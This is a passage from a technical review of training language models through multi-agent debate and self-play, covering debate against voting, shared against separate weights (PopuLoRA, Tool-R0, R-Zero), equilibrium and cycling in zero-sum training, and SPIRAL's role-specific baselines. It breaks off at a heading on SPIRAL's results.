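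Some of the benefit may not have come from debating. Models trained only on questions with at least one round of critique scored 4.4 points lower, on average, than models trained on all the questions, including those on which the debaters agreed from the start. The full set was also larger, which may account for the difference. A second round of training lowered accuracy more often than it raised it, and no gain exceeded 0.8 points. Subramaniam and colleagues found much the same when they trained a single model.

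**SDRL** trains the model to answer again after reading other solutions, a step that a vote leaves out. The model first writes eight answers to a problem. In the better-performing version of SDRL, it then reads one solution that reached the most common answer and one that reached the second most common, and answers again. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong answers −1 at both stages, so copying the more popular solution is rewarded only when it is right. The baseline used the same reinforcement learning method and problems but trained only on first answers.

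Liu and colleagues tested five copies of each trained model on four mathematics benchmarks, taking one vote on their initial answers and another after one round of debate. With Qwen3-8B, debate lowered the baseline's average from 54.2% to 53.6% but raised the SDRL model's from 56.7% to 61.6%. The effect was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, where debate added 1.7 points with SDRL and 0.8 without it. SDRL also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average when answering alone, from 52.7% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because SDRL training includes up to eight debate responses per problem in addition to the eight first answers.

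**MADA-RL** trains six adapters, which are small sets of additional weights on a shared, frozen model. Three adapters serve as generators and three as critics. If a is the share of generators that answered correctly, a critic's response receives the training score

A = 2(c − a) + length bonus

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ignoring length, a correct critic scores +2 when every generator was wrong and 0 when every generator was right. Pulici and colleagues intended this to reward critics for fixing mistakes instead of repeating correct answers.

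Under this formula, a correct answer always scores 2 points more than a wrong one, whatever the generators did. Since a doesn't depend on the critic's response, subtracting it in a basic policy-gradient method changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. The experiments fit this analysis. Replacing the formula with GRPO's usual score lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 41.1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Using one generator and one critic adapter three times, instead of three different ones of each, lowered accuracy by a similarly uncertain 0.6 percentage points.

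MADA-RL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%, using the same six-answer procedure before and after training. Two models whose weights were all trained on larger datasets scored higher under that procedure, at 43.1% and 44.3%. Pulici and colleagues say they have not compared MADA-RL with voting at equal test-time compute.

### Whether debate improves on a vote

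That missing comparison is central to a wider dispute. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting produces most of the gains credited to debate. They had five copies of a model, without further training, answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote over the first answers with several forms of debate. The vote was more accurate for both models below, even though the debates generated more answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

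The whole gap for Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and that form of debate averaged 73.4%. The Llama result is more robust, since voting still leads by more than 2 points when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate might not help. They represent a debater's belief as a weight αₖ for each possible answer k, and the debater gives answer k with probability

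pₖ = αₖ / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

After reading the other answers, a debater adds one to αₖ, its weight on answer k, for each debater that chose k. Suppose its weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from debaters who are also right 60% of the time. On average three are right and two are wrong, which brings the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 60%. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise it to 70% and one right answer would lower it to 40%. A debater's beliefs can therefore change in any one debate while their expected accuracy stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

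The result assumes that debaters count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that it can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. The two theories don't contradict each other because they make different assumptions, and experiments have to determine which assumptions fit real models.

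Tests with matched budgets mostly support Choi and colleagues, at least for models without debate training. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks. It had no advantage over the vote, and scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the debaters reread each other's answers.

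Other results slightly favor debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate had a small average lead over voting, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out. A workshop study cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found debate 1.3 points ahead at equal compute, within the margin of uncertainty. In that study, no arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

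The best reply to the objection is that debaters can learn to judge reasoning. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, make a similar case for training several models together, on the grounds that ready-made models may not gain from collaborating. In SDRL, Liu and colleagues add a term to the belief update for a debater's own critique of what it has read. If that critique favours the right answer more strongly than the debater's existing belief does, expected accuracy rises with each round. The gains shrink over time, and the debaters' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, N debaters are worth only about

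N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five debaters with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as fewer than two.

SDRL's results support the claim that training can make debate useful, because the same debate procedure hurt the baseline model and helped the trained one. They don't settle whether debate is the best use of computing power, because the reported gain from debate compares ten responses with five. Voting over the trained Qwen3-8B's answers, with 32 answers on three benchmarks and four answers on the fourth, gave an average of 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for debate. But voting used many more answers than debate on most of the benchmarks, so a fair comparison would need equal budgets.

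### When debaters agree on a wrong answer

For training, a debate's effect on errors matters as much as its effect on average accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three that first split two to one and later became unanimous. In 73% to 83% of these cases, depending on the model, the group settled on the initial majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In longer runs, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% when the models reflected on their answers without debating. So unanimity after a debate is much weaker evidence of correctness than unanimity among independent samples.

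A group can also give a wrong final answer even when one of its members had found the correct one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on a difficult arithmetic benchmark, at least one copy of Ministral-3-8B produced the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the team's final accuracy was 20.7%. Filtering for full agreement would not reliably remove such errors from a training set. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9% in debates that stopped early because everyone agreed.

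The experiments on vote training showed that wrong labels do the most damage when their errors follow a shared pattern, and debate may introduce such errors. Srivastava and colleagues found that debaters tended to prefer the longer of two conflicting explanations, even when its logic was weaker. If this preference decided many votes, the wrong labels would all favour long answers, much like the length-based errors in the vote-training experiments. No one has measured whether debate labels cause the same problem, but a developer could check by comparing the length of winning and losing responses on problems with known answers.

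Changing the debaters' instructions can reduce blind agreement. Srivastava and colleagues required each debater to say why its own answer might be wrong, find a flaw in two other explanations, and add a new reasoning step before changing its answer. On GSM-Plus, this cut the rate at which debaters adopted wrong answers without new reasoning from 0.28 to 0.13. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that ordinary debate also broke up existing majorities. On one dataset, the share of questions with no majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2%, but it stayed at 0.4% when debaters had to name the grounds for each claim.

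The mix of models in a group also affects how often debate corrects a wrong majority. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. Most of these corrections happened in the first exchange, so adding rounds is unlikely to make up for a lack of variety.

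## Sharing one set of weights or training several models

Two players in a training game can share all of their weights, most of them or none. The choice affects how much memory training needs, whether practice in one role harms the other, and how likely the players are to make the same mistakes. In Multiagent finetuning, debaters with separate weights had a small advantage in the first round of training. Most of the other evidence comes from games in which one player sets problems for another to solve.

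### Three ways to assign the weights

*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training groups of language models, describes the choice as a mapping from roles to models. Developers can assign every role to one model (full sharing), give each role its own model (full separation), or let a few related roles share a model. Full separation allows the most specialisation but requires the most memory and computing power.

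Adapters are a cheaper kind of separation. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a correction to some of the frozen base model's weight matrices. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the correction is

ΔW = BAᵀ

where A and B each have d rows and only r columns. Training then adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one sixty-fourth as many. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and full training needs several times more. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, put the size of one adapter at tens of megabytes, so a single base model can serve many players.

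Fully separate models don't all have to be in GPU memory at once. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a training system that loads each model when its turn comes and frees the memory afterwards.

### Transfer and interference between roles

The main argument for sharing weights, apart from saving memory, is that practice in one role can help with the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model both to write optimization problems and to solve them. To write a problem, the model has to produce a valid mathematical formulation and working code, and a solver needs the same skills.

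The argument against sharing weights is that the two roles may pull them in different directions. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this in a game between an attacker and a defender with opposed rewards. The cosine similarity between the two roles' gradients averaged −0.008, and it was negative in 66% of 500 episodes, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The conflict was systematic but very weak. Separate adapters remove this direct interference, because an update to one player's adapter doesn't change the other's.

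Both effects may have appeared in an experiment with cooperating roles. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which answers questions from them. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but dedicated adapters then overtook it and their lead kept growing.

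Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, with 36 training runs on mathematics and programming. They used three cooperative workflows and three model sizes, and trained each combination once with a shared adapter and once with an adapter for each type of role. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every pair and usually peaked higher. For example, in one workflow, three voters answer a mathematics problem and an aggregator writes the final answer. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached 50.9% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one.

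Much of the shared adapter's slowness came from how training weighted the roles. The loss averaged each response over its own tokens, so a 100-token verdict counted as much as a 5,000-token solution, and each verdict token counted 50 times as much as each solution token. The aggregator's short responses therefore had too much influence on the shared weights, and the voters learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles by response length in this workflow, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones, reached a similar peak, and then declined as they had. A developer who compares shared and separate weights without balancing the roles may mistake a weighting problem for a conflict between the roles.

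Separate adapters did not always improve results. Zeng and colleagues also trained a single model on its own and then used it in every role, which matched or beat two of the three jointly trained workflows. The third workflow, a loop in which an evaluator can send an answer back for revision, did better than the single model, but only with separate adapters. Each of the 36 runs used one random seed, so small differences may be noise. Zeng and colleagues also note that in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an earlier comparison, the better option changed with the task and model size.

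### PopuLoRA

In problem-setting games, the standard single-model baseline is *Absolute Zero* (2025). One model writes small programming exercises and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. In each exercise, the model either finds an input that produces a given output, predicts a program's output, or works out a program from examples.

PopuLoRA replaces the single model with four teachers, which write the exercises, and four students, which solve them. All eight are adapters on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model. If ρ is the share of a student's attempts that succeed, the teacher's reward is

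- −1 if the exercise is invalid;
- 0 if no attempt succeeds;
- 1 − ρ otherwise.

The student receives +1 for each correct answer, −0.5 for each wrong answer in the right format and −1 for each badly formatted one. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts, its success rate ρ is 0.25 and the teacher's reward is 0.75. The teacher's reward would rise to 0.875 if only one attempt succeeded, but would be zero if they all failed. The teacher is therefore rewarded for setting harder exercises, as long as that student can still sometimes solve them.

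Each of the 200 training steps begins by pairing teachers with students of similar strength, using a rating system like those in competitive games. The teachers write exercises, the students attempt them, and the system updates all eight adapters. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered or combined copies of the strongest adapters. Altered copies have random noise added to a third of their components, while combined copies take each component from one of two parents. The new adapters recovered their parents' performance within about 20 steps.

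During training, the single model's solve rate climbed to nearly 100% while its programs became shorter and simpler. By step 100, one of its exercises was a function that multiplied a number by three. In the population, solve rates rose and fell repeatedly as teachers found harder exercises and students caught up. The teachers' programs also grew more complex and covered more kinds of structure, which suggests that the population was not just cycling unproductively, as players can in rock-paper-scissors.

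The single model's reward for proposing also favours difficult exercises, so the reward formula alone doesn't explain why the model drifted towards easy ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the drift to using one network both to write the exercises and to set their difficulty. A run with just one teacher and one student, each with its own adapter, avoided the collapse, which supports this explanation. The drift may not be inevitable. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), an analysis of Absolute Zero, found that the proposer generated diverse and progressively harder questions. But the model's outputs lost variety during training, and the base model still limited its reasoning ability.

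### How much the population contributed

In the main results, the population's average score was 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model. On MATH-500 the scores were 69.8% and 59.4%. The gains on two easier programming benchmarks were under 2 points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also give a fuller breakdown with somewhat different figures:

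| System | LiveCodeBench (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of ten benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| One model in both roles | 16.5 | 65.5 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student: teacher | 16.6 | 72.2 | 44.9 |
| One teacher and one student: student | 17.3 | 73.8 | 45.4 |
| Four of each: teachers | 27.1 | 69.8 | 44.9 |
| Four of each: students | 27.4 | 70.0 | 45.5 |
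| Eight of each, after 100 steps: teachers | 21.1 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Eight of each, after 100 steps: students | 20.9 | 66.6 | 42.5 |

Here the single model scores 65.5% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the population's lead on that benchmark is much smaller and less certain. The population also trails the single model slightly on two other mathematics benchmarks. The gain on LiveCodeBench is much larger than the reported variation.

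The table also suggests that most of the average improvement came from separating the two roles. One teacher and one student did as well overall as four of each, and better on MATH-500. The larger population was clearly better only on LiveCodeBench. The groups of eight did no better on average than the single model, although they had completed only half the training.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues call their comparison "per-adapter compute-matched". This means that each adapter in the population processes as many tokens and receives as many updates as the single model. It leaves at least three differences uncontrolled:

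- **Total training.** The population of eight completes 1,600 adapter updates, compared with 200 for the single model. Since the adapters share the base model's computation, this took only 80 hours instead of 61 on the same machine.
- **Practice in each role.** The single model has to learn both jobs from its share of training, while each adapter in the population learns only one.
- **Inherited learning.** An adapter that combines two parents benefits from the updates that both received, so its own 200 steps understate the training behind it.

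A single model with eight times as many attempts per update would test the first difference, and eight single models recombined in the same way would test the third. Longer training alone may not help much, because the single model was already solving nearly all of its own exercises. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared their adapters with the public Absolute Zero model, which had all its weights trained for 300 steps. The best student matched or beat that model on most benchmarks, but the researchers had chosen that student by its test scores.

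### Tool-R0

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested shared weights more directly. The task is tool calling, in which a model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted command, such as a flight search with the right dates. A Generator writes a request, a menu of tools and the correct call, and a Solver tries to produce that call. Both start as copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and then train separately.

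The difficulty reward differs from PopuLoRA's. The Generator earns the full amount when the Solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of its attempts. Outside that range the reward falls off smoothly, and it is zero if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the two formulas give:

| Successful attempts | PopuLoRA teacher's reward | Tool-R0 difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.58 |
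| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 |

Tool-R0 therefore doesn't push the Generator to write exercises at the limit of the Solver's ability, where a flawed exercise is easy to mistake for a hard one. It also rewards the Generator for correct formatting, for requests that make sense, and for tool calls that match the requests.

Training alternates between the Generator and the Solver over three rounds. In each round, the Generator trains first, then writes 10,000 candidate tasks. The system removes duplicates and unreliable answers, and the Solver trains on the remaining 2,000 tasks in order of difficulty. The average score on five tool-calling benchmarks rose from 24.85% to 47.84%.

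The gain was much smaller when the two roles shared weights:

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24.85 |
| Shared weights | 30.42 |
| Separate weights, Generator doesn't train | 41.65 |
| Separate weights, no difficulty reward | 43.54 |
| Full Tool-R0 | 47.84 |

Using a separate, frozen Generator gave results 11 points better than training one that shared weights with the Solver. In this setting, protecting the Solver from the Generator's updates helped more than letting the Generator adapt.

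Acikgoz and colleagues offer two explanations. The roles differ greatly, since the Generator has to explore an almost unlimited range of requests while the Solver has to follow precise rules. Their rewards also push shared weights in conflicting directions, so the model forgets what it learned in one role while it trains in the other. Both explanations are plausible, but the ablation only compares final scores, so it doesn't separate the effect of conflicting updates from that of training the roles in alternation, where each phase can overwrite what the model learned in the previous one.

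### Whether this applies to debate and negotiation

Acikgoz and colleagues qualify their conclusion by saying that shared weights work well in games such as Go and poker, where both players pursue the same kind of objective with the same kinds of move. AlphaGo Zero's single network learned from playing both sides, and what it learned about a position as Black was also useful when it played White.

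PopuLoRA and Tool-R0 are problem-setting games, in which the players do different jobs. A judged debate between two advocates is closer to Go, because both players build arguments and rebut the other side, and only the assigned answer differs. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both need to make offers, interpret replies and recognise a good deal. SPIRAL trains one policy for both players in simple games, including a negotiation. When the players' jobs are this similar, there is less reason to expect a loss as large as Tool-R0's 17 points.

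Symmetry is a matter of degree, though. In a debate between an author and a critic who only looks for errors, the roles differ almost as much as a Generator's and a Solver's. A negotiation can also give one side private information or a different set of actions. The problem-setting experiments show that shared weights can fail badly when roles differ, but neither trained debaters or negotiators, so they can't show where debate or negotiation falls on that scale. A direct test would train models on the same debate task, once with shared weights and once with separate ones, with equal total computing power and balanced weighting between the roles.

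### A separate problem-setter can still narrow

Separate weights don't guarantee variety. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied R-Zero, which, like Tool-R0, trains its proposer and solver separately. R-Zero has no interpreter or answer key. The solver answers each mathematics problem ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on the share a of those answers that agree with the most common one:

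r = min(a, 1 − a) if a is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise

If five of the ten answers agree, the proposer earns 0.5, the maximum. If seven agree, it earns 0.3, and if nine agree, it earns nothing because the problem is too easy. A further penalty discourages problems with similar wording.

The proposer still narrowed its range of problems almost at once. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter models, so the typical problem became too easy to earn a reward. Measures of the variety of problem types levelled off at the same point. Simple measures of repeated wording barely changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed the collapse.

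Dineen and colleagues suggest that games such as Go avoid this problem because their rules restrict what counts as a difficult position. In language, a proposer can find a few templates that make a solver give inconsistent answers, whether or not the problems are interesting. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, gives a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary zero probability in each batch, sparing the tokens needed for formatting. Because the selection changes with each batch, the proposer can't rely on one template.

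With the 8-billion-parameter models, ordinary R-Zero raised the solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 38.9% to 39.4%, while hiding 25% of the vocabulary raised it to 43.8%. With the smaller models, ordinary R-Zero scored 38.3%, hiding 15% of the vocabulary gave 39.3% and hiding 25% gave 36.5%. The smaller model seems to have had too little capacity to write good problems with so many words missing.

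Dineen and colleagues also checked whether the problems themselves had improved. They took the final problems from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. The new model averaged 41.3% when trained on the problems from vocabulary dropout and 38.2% when trained on those from ordinary R-Zero. This comparison removes the effects of unreliable rewards and of the live pairing between proposer and solver, so the higher score probably comes from the more varied problems.

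With or without vocabulary dropout, the share of problems for which the proposer gave a correct answer fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. Disagreement among the solver's answers doesn't show whether a problem is difficult or badly posed. A more capable proposer didn't solve this either. Pairing an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver gave a score of 38.8%, almost the same as two 4-billion-parameter models, and adding vocabulary dropout to that pair lowered the score by 1.4 points.

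### Training across model families

All these systems start their players from the same base model, so even separately trained opponents may share factual errors that the base model learned. Models from different families, trained on different data, should share fewer of these errors.

There is little direct evidence on this, even for debates without training. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that 81.5% of the debate studies it covered used copies of one model within a debate, while 27.8% mixed models (some did both). It warns that a mixed group may do better only because one member is more capable. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for example, compares groups made up of one model with groups in which GPT-OSS-120B replaces one member, which changes both the variety and the ability of the group. It does not train any of the models on the debates.

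A few systems train models from different families together. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) lets models learn side by side and exchange experience while each keeps its own weights and goals. Because the models tokenize text differently, the system has to convert each response before another model can learn from it. Of three ways to share, passing a successful answer to a model that had failed best balanced stable training with exposure to new solutions. The models help each other learn but do not compete for rewards.

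The closest case in a competitive game is *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trains a Challenger and a Solver as separate models, both from the Qwen family. A judge built on a Llama model scores the Solver's answers. The judge also learns, from pairs of answers whose ranking is assumed in advance. *J-Zero* ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer, and ranks an answer assembled from smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt.

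J-Zero beat the stronger of its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines, including R-Zero, got worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the judge's continued training, since a frozen judge gave weaker results. Their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a judge from a second model family, because it lacks a Qwen judge of equal ability. The two competing players also came from the same family, so the results don't show whether opponents from different families find more of each other's mistakes.

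## Keeping training stable when both players learn

Each player trains against an opponent that keeps changing, whether or not the two share weights. Game theory explains why this can still produce a strong player in a zero-sum game, and why the players can instead cycle through the same strategies. Language-model training violates most of the conditions that the favourable results require, so stability depends on practical choices, such as how to score each role and which opponents to keep.

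### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. This is the highest average payoff the first player can be sure of, even against an opponent who knows its strategy:

v = max over π₁ of ( min over π₂ of J₁(π₁, π₂) )

A strategy that reaches this maximum is an equilibrium strategy, and it earns at least v against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and choosing each move with probability 1/3 guarantees it. A policy that reaches an equilibrium by playing only against itself will therefore also earn at least v against opponents it never trained with.

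In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, but it may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. General-sum games lack this guarantee, because a player can do worse when the other one departs from the equilibrium.

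### Cycling and fictitious play

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best response to its latest opponent keeps cycling through the three moves. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that if such a sequence of best responses converges, the result is an equilibrium, but that it may never converge, even in games without hidden information.

Training can remain unstable even though a language model can randomise its moves instead of switching from pure rock to pure paper. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of converging to an equilibrium.

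Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the opponent's whole record. Suppose both players open with rock, then always choose the best response to the other's past moves, and keep their current move when two are equally good. Both then make the same moves:

| Rounds played | Latest run of identical moves | Rock (%) | Paper (%) | Scissors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
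| 10 | 6 × scissors | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 64 | 18 × rock | 44 | 23 | 33 |
| 1,489 | 93 × paper | 33 | 35 | 31 |

The latest move never settles, and streaks of the same move get longer, but rock, paper and scissors each approach a third of all moves played. After 1,489 rounds, a player who kept repeating the latest move would lose to scissors every time. If the player instead picked moves at random from the whole record, no opponent could average more than about 0.02 per round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore warns against reporting only the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from a zero-sum self-play run, and calls that checkpoint the worst thing the run produced.

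The shares converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. They also converge when all the players have identical interests, as *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that convergence is not guaranteed in general-sum games, which include most negotiations.

### Conditions that language-model training does not meet

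The first condition is that each player finds a best response. A language model takes only a few gradient steps before its opponent changes, so it may not find one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a version of fictitious play that allows approximate best responses. It uses reinforcement learning to find the response and supervised learning to imitate the player's own average behaviour. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that the approximation can still be poor, because learning stalls in a local minimum or the network cannot represent the strategy it needs.

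Convergence also applies to the average of past play, whereas developers usually keep the last checkpoint. To play the average, they would have to choose a past checkpoint at random for each game or train another model to imitate all the checkpoints. Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't carry the same guarantee.

Training rewards used in practice can also break the zero-sum condition. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 10 points from a player who makes an invalid move, and *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an overlong response a score of −1.5. The opponent does not gain what the penalized player loses, so the payoffs no longer add up to a constant.

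Finally, the guarantee applies only to the game. An equilibrium strategy for poker may be useless for algebra, so any claim of transfer to other tasks needs separate evidence.

### Opponent pools

Drawing opponents from a pool of saved checkpoints approximates fictitious play with little compute. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks the latest checkpoint with probability p and otherwise picks uniformly among the earlier ones. With ten checkpoints and p = 0.5, the latest appears in half the games and each of the others in about one game in 18. Raising p gives more practice against strong opponents but less variety.

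*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a larger system, in which the learner races against its own past checkpoints in 75% of cases, with more weight on recent ones. The run saves a checkpoint every 100 iterations and ends with about 55. The remaining opponents come from a fixed league of 20 policies, four of which ignore other racers and minimise lap time. The league provides styles of play that the learner's past checkpoints might never include.

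Training against a pool of past checkpoints does not always help. In the card game Big 2, training against the current policy beat training against past checkpoints in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with one learning method and by 3.7 to 6.1 with another. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) explains that a pool broadens the range of opponents but weakens the pressure from an opponent at the learner's own level. A pool is therefore best treated as a safeguard against cycling, and it may not be worth using when a run shows no sign of cycling.

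There is less evidence from language models. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a language model on a repeated game between a seeker and a hider, using a frozen copy of its previous version as the opponent. Over three rounds of training, the seeker's average payoff in self-play rose from 6.8 to 17 points per match, and the hider's fell by the same amount. In a separate run against a frozen copy of the starting model, performance rose and fell across six checkpoints.

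### SPIRAL: one policy, two roles and three games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested whether self-play in simple games improves a language model's general reasoning. One policy played both sides of three text games:

- **Tic-tac-toe**, in which both players see everything.
- **Kuhn poker**, which has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card and can check, bet, call or fold.
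- **Simple Negotiation**, in which the players trade five resources that each of them values differently. The player whose holdings gain more value wins, which makes this negotiation zero-sum.

On each turn the model writes some reasoning and then a move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The model always plays against its current self, with no pool of other opponents. Training lasted 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs for a 4-billion-parameter model.

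### The role-specific baseline

The method raises the probability of a player's responses in proportion to its final payoff R:

average update = E[ R ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. As with the scores in MADA-RL, subtracting a constant b from R changes the noise in the update but not its average, because probabilities always add up to 1:

E[ b ∇log π(y|x) ] = b ∇( sum of π(y|x) over all y ) = b ∇1 = 0

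Li and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, the noise is lowest when b equals the player's expected payoff.

A single baseline for both players would be useless here. Their payoffs average zero in every game, so it would settle at zero and subtract nothing. SPIRAL instead keeps a running average for each game G and role p, and subtracts it to get the advantage A:

b(G,p) ← 0.95 b(G,p) + 0.05 R

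A = R − b(G,p)

Suppose the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. The same result then counts differently for each:

| Result for the player | Advantage as first player | Advantage as second player |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Draw | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss | −1.3 | −0.7 |

A win from the weaker position earns more credit, and a draw counts against the favored player. With no draws, the first player wins 65% of games, so its average advantage is 0.65 × 0.7 − 0.35 × 1.3 = 0.

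The baseline has to be updated during training because each role's chance of winning changes. In SPIRAL's self-play, the first player's win rate rose from 42.7% at the start to 62.4% at step 400. A running average with these weights depends mostly on the last 20 or so games, so it can track such a change.

It works less well when each game comes up only rarely. Li and colleagues trained on a large collection of game variants, and found that with a separate running average for each variant and role, benchmark scores soon fell below their starting point and stayed there for most of the run. Their alternative combines two estimates:

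b = (K ȳ + κ m) / (K + κ)

ȳ is the average payoff in the K other games of the same variant and role in the current batch. m is a prediction from the variant's rules and size, fitted to all earlier games, and κ sets its weight. With five games per variant, K is 4, so κ = 4 weights the two estimates equally. This method beat the running averages by 0.5 to 2.2 points on four models, though it also used an estimate of how good each position was, which may account for part of the difference.

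### Thinking collapse

Without role-specific baselines, the reasoning of SPIRAL's model shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until the model answered with only a move such as "bet". Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and place its onset at various points between 100 and 200 steps. Mathematics accuracy fell from 35% to 12%, and the gradients spiked erratically before dropping to nearly zero. With the baselines, reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the gradients remained steady.

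A model can stop reasoning during these games, because the reward depends only on the outcome and it can play three-card poker passably without writing anything first. Once it always gives the same short answer, it has no alternatives to learn from. Li and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate game moves with the reasoning removed. Its average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 45.5% to 28.8%, and it began almost every response with the final answer.

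Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, but the size of the effect is puzzling. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the mean squared multiplier in the update is 1 without a baseline and 1 − b² with a baseline b, a reduction of only 9% for b = 0.3. Noisy gradients would better explain the collapse if some games were much more lopsided than the overall win rates suggest.

In the MARSHAL experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Kuhn poker without role-specific averages. Removing the averages lowered its score as first player only from 79.0 to 75.4 on Kuhn poker, but from 63.9 to 35.7 on Leduc Hold'em, a harder poker game it had not practised. The effect was mild for a model trained on a cooperative card game in which both roles earn similar amounts. The averages thus mattered for transfer, but the model could still play its training game without them. Yuan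 and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason, while SPIRAL's main experiments used base models, so fragile reasoning at the start may also contribute to instability.

### SPIRAL's results

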